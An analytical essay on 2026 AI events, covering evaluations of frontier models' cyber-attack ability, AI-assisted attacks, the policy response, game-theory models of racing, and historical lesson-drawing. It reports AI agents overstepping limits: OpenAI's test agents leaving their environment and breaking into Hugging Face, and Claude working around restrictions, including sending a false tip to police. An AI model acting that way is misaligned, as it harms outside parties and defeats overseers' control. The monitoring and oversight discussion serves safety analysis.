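In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times, as often as Mythos had in April, so a second company already had a model nearly as capable.

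AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also compares both models with the earlier trend. The institute measures how many hours a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend, whereas the cost of DeepSeek's V3 had been fairly close to what its trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend. It had only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all of them every time, so the test could no longer measure Mythos's limits.

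### The doubts of May

Six weeks after the announcement, Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that many security professionals were calmer than the politicians. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but said the known facts about its use in the field did not justify the response.

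The sceptics had good arguments. Someone with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and ranking them, then fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that criminals were already very good without AI and could carry out a ransomware attack in under an hour. Mythos also needed a lot of computing power and a carefully built software environment to work well, which limited who could use it.

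Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, accused it of fear-based marketing, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun was also sceptical. The announcement raised Anthropic's standing, and a company that gains from alarm might well sound the alarm whether or not the danger is real, so the announcement alone was weak evidence. But the AI Security Institute does not sell Mythos, and its results did not depend on Anthropic's motives. In November OpenAI issued a similar warning about its own GPT-6.2 Astra, rating it "Critical" for cyber capability.

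The same Reuters article included some replies to the sceptics. The person with early access agreed that Mythos could find more flaws than earlier models from a vaguer request, which makes it easier for less skilled people to use. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected the need for special computing arrangements to disappear fairly soon. On May 11 Google had announced that it had caught a major criminal group using AI to discover an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Google called it the first such case.

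The institute's results are compatible with the sceptics' claim that bug-finding AI was nothing new. Earlier models could find plenty of bugs, but they could not complete an attack on a whole network.

### What a quiet month could prove

No disaster happened in the first month, but how much that should have reassured anyone depends on which claim they had in mind.

Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance to the claim that criminals with a model like Mythos could do far more damage than before. Criminals did not have Mythos in April, so a quiet month was very likely whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the probability of a quiet month was 0.97 if the claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. The Bayes factor is then 0.98, and the analyst should still put the chance at just under 50%.

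The analyst might also have given a 50% chance that a wave of attacks would start within weeks. The probability of a quiet month was perhaps 0.4 if that claim was true and 0.95 if it was false. The Bayes factor is then 0.42, which lowers the analyst's belief to 30%. The quiet month was therefore decent evidence against the most urgent version of the alarm, but almost no evidence about what would happen once attackers had better tools.

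A quiet month could not show that Project Glasswing was unnecessary either, because one would also expect a quiet month if restricting the model worked. By June 2 the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organizations. That figure counts flaws found rather than fixed, so it doesn't resolve the sceptics' point about repairs.

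A better time to test the April warning was several months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, looks at models that anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. The best of them performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also applied to Mythos, attackers would get a comparable model between August and November.

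### The attacks of autumn

American and British officials spent much of the year predicting a rise in attacks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks in months rather than years. In September CyberScoop quoted "The wave is coming" from Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division.

On November 3 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. He pointed out that the developers of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

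Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It may have received the information late. If so, a quiet month is even weaker evidence than it looks, because attacks can start rising weeks before the authorities notice. The two statements may also concern different attacks, since most of the autumn attacks did not need newly discovered flaws.

The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report certain leaks of personal data. The table's counts of leaks through unauthorized access are from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent trends.

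| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Japanese companies filed about two-thirds as many reports in 16 days of October as in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives that year's total as 1,256. Something clearly changed in October, though the figures exaggerate it somewhat. A company and its contractor may both report the same incident, so one break-in at a contractor with many clients can produce many reports. The October figures are also preliminary.

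The table sorts incidents by month and number of people affected, not by the tools the attackers used. *Double Trouble* (2026), from Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. That seems likely given what other countries saw at the same time, but the counts cannot show how large AI's share was.

On December 5 the FBI warned that since at least October, attackers had been using AI against organizations around the world, including governments and police forces. It named no victims or culprits and gave no number of incidents. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI called the campaigns "SI-enabled", where SI stands for super intelligence, but it used that term because an executive order requires it in place of artificial intelligence, so the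 wording is no evidence of how capable the tools were.

### What the attackers used

The April warning was about a secret model that could find unknown flaws. The autumn attackers mostly used other tools. According to the NCSC, they combined freely available attack software with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports the NCSC's view that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough but gave typical attackers no new capability.

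ARTEX, a program for testing an organization's security, drew the most attention of any tool. Its developers released it in July, and criminals were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, which they had not done when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The FBI's description of the change, in Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026), is accurate for the work between choosing a target and stealing the data.

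ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but a search for exposed copies up to late November found 8,427. About nine in ten first appeared after ARTEX left GitHub. Some copies belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. The spread of such software may explain the timing of the attacks at least as well as any improvement in the models.

The open models of the summer were also clearly weaker than Mythos. On the institute's tests, the best of them, GLM-5.2, resembled Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in an American government test that NIST published. But in 41 attempts it never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

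But the open models were cheap. The institute estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. An attacker who can try thousands of organizations for a dollar or two each does not need a very capable model, much as Ukraine can afford to lose most of its long-range drones. Restricting Mythos could do little to stop attackers from using cheap open models this way.

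The evidence does not rule out that the strongest models contributed. Illegal resellers may have sold access to some of them, and investigators have not published how often.

### Capability, timing and response

Anthropic's claim about capability was right. AISI confirmed much of it in April, and by December it had answered a question that its first tests left open. It had spent five months working with the NCSC and a security company to build Zero Energy, a harder simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

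GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at the UK's hardest cybersecurity test, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that British officials had not expected any model to succeed until 2027 (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, Geo News, 2026). Officials had been alarmed since April but still underestimated how quickly the models would improve.

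The network again had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The result therefore shows that AI can defeat better security settings, but not yet that it can defeat an alert security team.

The warnings are harder to judge on timing because few gave a date. Anthropic wrote that it would not be long before such abilities spread, and the security organizations wrote of the near term. Attacks rose about five or six months later, so people who expected a wave in April or May were wrong, as were those who took the calm in May as a sign that none was coming. The Five Eyes' "months" fits best, partly because the word covers anything from two to eleven months.

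The attacks did come when attackers should have been getting models as good as Mythos, if open models kept to their usual delay, but the timing means less than it seems to because the attackers were apparently using weaker models. If open models take a similar time to match GPT-6.2 Astra, attackers could have something comparable in the first half of 2027. In November the NCSC said that attackers' tools offered nothing new, and a week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The delay helps to explain why it said both, because the first statement was about the tools criminals had and the second was about the best models in existence.

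The bank meetings took little effort and were useful whatever happened next. Project Glasswing was also a reasonable precaution. It gave defenders a head start on fixing flaws they would have had to fix anyway, and Anthropic later relaxed the restriction. From October 6, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. Nobody can say how many attacks the project prevented. The autumn attacks used no new flaws, perhaps because partners had fixed the most dangerous ones, or perhaps only because criminals found enough poorly secured systems to attack without needing new ones.

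The response was weakest on basic security. In April the institute had advised every organization to install updates promptly, control who has access to its systems and keep proper logs. This was probably the most useful lesson anyone drew from Mythos, since it would help against a weak model as well as a strong one. If nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw were preventable, many organizations had still not followed this advice by November. Governments may have overreacted slightly to one model in April, but ordinary companies and public bodies did more harm by doing too little about their own security.

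## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and whether accidents change policy

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, although no one had told them to. Safety researchers had warned of accidents like this for years, and some security experts had thought that only a real one would push governments to regulate AI. So far the attack has led to many proposals, but few have become rules.

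Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had got into some of the company's internal data sets and credentials. The company did not know whose agent it was, and it went to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

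OpenAI's first account left a lot out. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies asked for more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on July 23. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

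### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

The companies acted fastest. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) accepted that stricter controls would slow its research. A week later it said it had shut down the more capable of the two models involved, a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

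OpenAI now also requires automatic monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in such training or in tests. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

These measures match the causes of the accident fairly well. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its training runs, but not the tests that went wrong. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little too optimistic, because OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

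The company had also missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident over related activity, but the leaders in charge did not understand how serious it was, and testing resumed after some repairs. OpenAI could have investigated these small events with little effort, but it underreacted to them and responded strongly only after a public one.

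The attack does not show that ordinary chatbots are likely to break into companies, because OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to find out how well they could attack. In a later test, models were up to 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure, or even less, when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

Poor supervision at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation, though, because something similar happened at Anthropic. Its Claude model got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organizations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Anthropic's October 9 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked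 around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, it sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report this.

Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That is a strong response to small harms, but it is defensible because the harms could have been larger and the main drawback is that some tests become less realistic. However, Anthropic and OpenAI made these changes voluntarily and can reverse them at any time.

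### Proposals and binding rules

Politicians also reacted within days. On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend, including by ordering the developer to shut the model down.

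| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 onward | OpenAI tightens controls and pauses some training | None, a company decision |
| July 23 | Lieu and Moran propose the AI Kill Switch Act | None unless Congress passes it |
| July 23 | Six House members propose independent security audits of the most powerful models | None unless Congress passes it |
| July 23 | The White House confirms that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, is monitoring the situation | None |
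| October 9 | Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | None, a company decision |
| October | The EU's AI Office asks both companies for information | Uses powers under an existing law |
| December | The European Commission reportedly prepares formal investigations | Could end in fines |

Only the European responses rest on binding rules, which the EU adopted before the accident. Its AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, disclosed the requests for information in October. Euronews reported that the companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

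On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc notes that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales. However, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the law exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents.

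The American government's toughest action of the summer came before the accident. In June it briefly imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the public version with added safeguards, after Amazon found a way around those safeguards. Kahn and Forlini (2026) describe in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* how Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, including its own staff, for about two weeks. The government issued a binding order within days of one company's technical finding, whereas the response to an actual break-in was to propose bills. Officials could use existing export controls in June, but they had no similar rule for accidents inside an AI company.

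Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the public knew of the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. No policy on advanced AI required them to tell even a government agency. Carmakers, by contrast, have to report crashes, and Cruise paid a fine for filing a false report about its robotaxi accident.

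Toner also argues that officials were wrong to focus on the moment of release. By July the White House was in practice making companies test their strongest models before releasing them. Such tests miss models that a company uses only internally, and one of those was mainly responsible for the attack. She suggests running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on a company's best models, released or not. In the longer run she would consider something like the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks.

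Her argument is a good test for the other proposals. Just before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before releasing them. He later said the attack was "precisely why" government agencies should be involved in testing. His proposed rule would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, although Warner could not have known this when he commented on the attack.

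A kill switch would also have been little use here. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. No official could have known which model to shut down before that date, and by then Hugging Face had contained the attack. A shutdown power might matter a great deal in a worse accident, but the delay in July came from poor detection.

### The Chinese ship

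Another AI error in 2026 could have done far more damage. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, reported that during the war with Iran that spring, American forces received intelligence that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The forces prepared to intercept it. Just before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

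The evidence for this story is moderate. Passages from CNN in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) make it possible to see how many people stand behind each part:

- Four anonymous sources described the plans to intercept the ship.
- Two of them said that armed troops were preparing to board.
- Two said that military aircraft were already in the air.
- One said that the report had "almost started a war".

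The US military's Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. Other outlets repeated CNN's report, so they do not independently confirm it. Four sources make it likely that something like this happened. But nobody has published the intelligence report, and CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the mistake was. The remark about a war is one person's opinion.

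The episode is weak evidence about AI, since chatbots were already known to make things up, but better evidence about the armed forces. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst used AI again to format the report, so it looked like any other. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services had no common guidelines for catching them.

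It is only slightly reassuring that officials caught this error in time. They might catch nine in ten such errors, or they might catch only half and let through as many as they stop. A single caught error is compatible with either rate.

The Maritime Executive called the episode with the Chinese ship a cautionary tale, but its article mentions no bill, inquiry or new rule that followed. Two bills and a White House statement followed within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. Boarding the ship by force could have killed many people, while the attack on Hugging Face exposed some data and credentials. AFP's story about the ship ended with a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI would escape human control, which has little to do with an analyst trusting a chatbot.

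### Why some accidents reach the political agenda

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this kind of difference in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that does harm or points to greater harm to come, and that affects a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials cannot quietly deal with the problem, or ignore it, before anyone else hears about it.

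The Hugging Face attack fits this definition well, but the ship does not, because officials knew about it in the spring and the public did not hear until September. By then there was no emergency, the documents were secret, and there was no company whose executives journalists could question. By Birkland's account, the ship would have drawn less attention than the attack even if it had been more dangerous.

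Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that an event's effect depended heavily on how the groups that cared about the problem were organized, since they use the event to promote what they already want. The clearest case of an event changing policy was the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for well over a decade. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised shipowners' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls.

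Some people expect AI accidents to open the way to regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not lead to rules on its own. But American regulators had now had several alarms in a few months, including Mythos, and he thought the trend was clear. This version of the claim is sensible because it depends on a series of events rather than on one accident. Connor Leahy of the campaign group Control AI said that people he had spoken to in Washington were already "freaking out quite a bit".

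The usual reply is that calling an accident a warning shot is an interpretation, and people have to argue about what it warned of. The reactions Kahn and Forlini collected the day after OpenAI's disclosure support this reply.

| Who | What the attack meant to them |
|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests AI models for safety | Society does not know how to build very capable agents safely |
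| Jake Williams, a security researcher | OpenAI probably failed to control its own laboratory |
| Clem Delangue, whose company hosts open models | Defenders need open models without restrictions |
| Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford | Governments will probably restrict open models, and will then owe people protection |

Delangue had a good practical reason for wanting more open models. While Hugging Face was fighting off the attack, American models refused to help, because requests to analyse an attack look much like requests to carry one out. His company used a Chinese open model instead. Trager, however, expected the same event to lead to fewer open models.

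OpenAI's own interpretation of the attack also served its interests. The company called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, which makes the lesson one for the whole industry, whereas Williams blames OpenAI. Kahn and Forlini add that admitting to having a dangerously capable model is partly a boast.

The July attack showed that AI agents can attack an outside company without any person telling them to, which someone could reasonably have doubted before. The case at Anthropic also counts against the view that the problem was only one badly run laboratory. People can still disagree about the remedy, and Birkland's research suggests that the best-organized group will have a large say in which one is adopted, whether or not its remedy is the best.

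### Three Mile Island

Some security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The original nuclear accident did provoke a strong response, but it is a mixed model to follow. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The building around the reactor held, little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear harm to people living nearby.

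Three Mile Island had an earlier warning, as OpenAI did. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and came to no serious harm. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to send plants clearer instructions, but none reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

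Part of the response dealt with these causes. President Carter's commission concluded that the main problems were with people, including their training and procedures, rather than equipment. Regulators demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. The power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from small incidents, which would have helped at Three Mile Island.

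The wider reaction against nuclear power is harder to defend. An accident that released little radiation was weak evidence that nuclear power was more dangerous than the alternative, which in America was often coal. Severnini (2017) studied the Tennessee Valley, where two large nuclear plants shut down in 1985 after regulators tightened inspections. Coal plants replaced almost all the lost electricity. Air pollution rose around those plants, and birth weights appear to have fallen in the most affected places.

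Three Mile Island was only one cause of this. The owner of the Tennessee plants had serious safety problems of its own. The accident also sped up a decline that had already begun. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising.

The strength of a response is a poor measure of whether people learned the right thing. Both parts of this response were strong, but only the rules on training followed from how the accident happened. Whether it made sense to turn against nuclear power depended on how it compared with coal. Few people made that comparison at the time, and the accident provided no evidence about it.

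### Would competitors race on regardless?

A different objection is that accidents will not slow AI companies or governments down even if everybody agrees on what they mean. The economist David Tan set out a mathematical version of it in December 2025. The current draft is Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

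- V is the value of AGI if it is safe.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- D is the cost of a disaster to each side.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying.

The payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a disaster would hit both sides whoever caused it. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

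advantage of leading = (1 − 2S)πV − I

A player who compares only these two options will therefore ignore the size of the disaster. Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), V is 100, the chance of safety is 80% and deployment costs 10.

| Cost of a disaster to each side | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading | Payoff if nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 | 0 |
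| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 | 0 |

In both rows each player would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse, because fewer deployments are worth the risk while the incentive to go first stays the same. He concludes that a warning shot, which makes people raise their estimate of D, will do little to slow the race.

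The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that the rival is certain to deploy if a player waits. Suppose the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nobody does. Waiting is then worth −100q in the first row, so leading is better only if q is above 30%. In the second row waiting is worth −200q, and the threshold rises to 65%. A worse disaster therefore does make it easier to hold back, unless the rival is certain to deploy.

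Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result for the research organization RAND in 2025. In their model, restraint can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan answers that they describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. But even a rival who is already racing might not deploy an unsafe system next.

A better defence of his view is that if the prize keeps growing, the rival will eventually find it worth deploying despite the risk. Each side then wants to move just before the other, which can bring the date forward step by step. How far forward depends on how fast safety research improves and whether each side can see what the other is doing. Tan accepts that reliable inspection would let a leader slow down while its rival was far behind, but expects a final sprint once both are close.

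Some other assumptions also matter:

**Both sides face the same chance of safety.** Tan shows that if each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, a worse disaster makes it more eager to go first. A warning shot could then speed up the race. But if an accident convinces a company that its own system has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%, its advantage from leading falls from 70 to 10 in the first row and to −40 in the second. In the second case, it should let the rival go first.

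The assumption that an accident changes only D, the harm from a catastrophe, does not fit the Hugging Face attack. People learned from the attack that AI agents are harder to control than they had thought, which lowers π, the chance of safety. They did not learn that a catastrophe would be worse. In the model, a lower π discourages deployment only slightly. With the figures above and equal safety on both sides, leading stays attractive until π falls to 10%.

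**The winner may not take almost everything.** In 2026 several companies had models of similar ability, and open models were only months behind. This is only weak evidence about AGI, which may turn out to be different from today's market. If the follower kept 45% of the value, the advantage of leading would be −2, and neither side would hurry.

Tan's model assumes that the damage falls equally on everyone. That may be true of human extinction, but not of the accidents most likely to serve as warnings. OpenAI lost research time and trust because of the attack, and it may yet be fined. Losses that fall on one developer do not cancel out as shared damage does. Tan himself recommends making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed AGI without independent safety certification. To remove the whole problem in his model, the deposit would have to be twice D, which he admits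 nobody could pay for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help.

He points out that China and the United States sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, and takes this as evidence that the race continues regardless of danger. But both countries would probably have done the same if their leaders did not believe the warnings, so this hardly favours his explanation over disbelief.

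OpenAI paused its largest training run while its rivals kept working, which a company that raced on regardless would not have done. The pause is not a clean test of the model, however, because the accident had hurt OpenAI in particular, and pausing some training is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AGI. OpenAI also released new models in November.

Tan allows one exception to his claim about warning shots. They can work if they are severe enough to make governments change competitors' payoffs, for example by imposing liability, as Congress did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. People who hope an accident will lead to regulation expect something similar, so they and Tan disagree less about how competitors behave than about whether an accident can get such a law passed. The Hugging Face attack has not yet led to one in the United States, but less than five months have passed, and Congress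 took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, so the lack of a law doesn't yet favor either view.

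## How often observers overgeneralize: counts and statistical tests

Historians remember the Spanish Civil War and the Gulf War of 1991 partly because so many observers drew bad lessons from them. Such cases can show how people misread events, but not how often they do. To estimate a base rate, researchers would need an unselected set of events, such as every foreign war that an army observed in a given century, and would have to judge each lesson by the same standard. Few researchers have tried anything like this. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, noted that most research on how states learn examined few cases, and he named only two studies of world politics with larger samples.

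Counting famous misreadings would greatly overstate how often observers misread events. Suppose observers misread 20 events out of 100. Writers make half of the misreadings famous because they ended in disaster, but only one in twenty of the 80 correct readings because they make dull stories. The public then hears of 10 misreadings and 4 correct readings, and concludes that observers go wrong 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

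### Small powers after two world wars

*Crucible of Beliefs* (Reiter, 1996) is one of the better attempts to go beyond famous cases. Reiter asked why some small powers in the twentieth century allied themselves with a great power in peacetime while others stayed neutral. For example, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway, which were neutral in the Second World War until Germany invaded them in 1940, later joined NATO. Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland, which stayed neutral throughout the war and were not invaded, did not join. Reiter calls such wars formative events and argues that states try to repeat what worked in the last one and avoid what failed.

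To test this statistically, he had to define success and failure. He counted neutrality as a failure if the country was invaded, since the main reason to be neutral is to stay out of the war. For alliances, he compared the population a country lost in the war with what it gained in the peace settlement, a measure he admitted was crude. If a country wanted a great-power ally but could not find one, he counted it as choosing alliance. He tried one version of the theory in which a small power learns from its own war, and another in which it learns from the experience of all small powers.

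The rival explanation was balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states seek allies when they face a dangerous neighbour. Reiter measured threat partly by comparing countries' military spending.

A small power's own experience in the last world war very strongly predicted its choice. Four measures of threat, taken together, added little. The usual statistic for improvement in fit was 5.39, and chance alone would produce a figure that high about a quarter of the time. But adding all seven of the other terms in Reiter's equation to the two about learning gave a statistic of 14.8, which chance would produce only about 4% of the time. Something besides wartime experience therefore mattered too. The claim in the publisher's summary of the 1996 book that leaders simply ignored the level of threat is a little too strong.

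Belgium fits Reiter's theory only half the time. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 despite its neutrality, and in 1920 Belgium made a military agreement with France, as the theory predicts. In 1936 it went back to neutrality, mainly because of domestic politics. Reiter counts this as a failure for both versions of his theory.

Relying heavily on one war doesn't necessarily lead to error. Belgium still lay between France and Germany in 1936, so 1914 was a rather good guide to what would happen in 1940, whereas Norway's successful neutrality in the First World War was a bad guide to the Second. Measuring how often small powers learned the wrong lesson would require comparing how they fared with how they would have fared under the other policy. Reiter did not attempt this, and he was careful to define "learning" in a way that doesn't require doing better afterwards. He also assumed that each world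 war replaced the lessons of the previous one, so his results can't show how much weight the earlier war kept.

There is still some reason to suspect error, because countries that looked only at their own war ignored most of the available evidence. Reiter points out that a country whose experience was not unusual would get a less biased lesson by looking at every small power's war as well as its own.

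Levy, reviewing the wider research in the same year, was more critical of statesmen. He wrote that inferences from experience often influence policy far more than "standard rules of evidence" would justify. He cites five leaders, from Harry Truman in Korea to George Bush in the Persian Gulf, who invoked the lesson of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. But leaders also invoke history to win support for policies they want for other reasons, so a count of the analogies in their speeches would include some that did not shape their decisions.

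Reiter's method largely avoids this problem because it compares what happened to a country with what it later did, regardless of what its leaders said. But geography could explain part of the link between invasions and alliances, because a country on an invasion route is more likely both to be invaded and to need an ally. Reiter's measures of threat accounted for some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

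### A tally of Sterling's wars

Brent Sterling's book on four foreign wars identifies at least five recurring failures by the American armed forces, according to Yang. The services let existing preferences decide what they noticed. They failed to establish what had happened. Powerful leaders used disputed lessons to push through programmes they wanted. The services ignored lessons unrelated to their current work, and they sometimes drew contradictory lessons.

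Americans drew a disputed lesson from the Crimean War of 1854–56. Jefferson Davis, then the American secretary of war, sent three officers to watch, but commanders on both sides kept them waiting in neutral areas. Davis and some army leaders later argued that masonry forts had allowed Russia to beat off the assaults, and that America should build more. They paid less attention to the attackers' failure to coordinate.

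The table below is a tally of selected cases that sorts the lessons Yang describes by rough verdict. "Stretched" means the war was weak evidence for the lesson, even if the lesson was true.

| War | Lesson | What happened to it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 1854–56 | Masonry forts stop assaults | Davis and others used it to justify more forts | Stretched |
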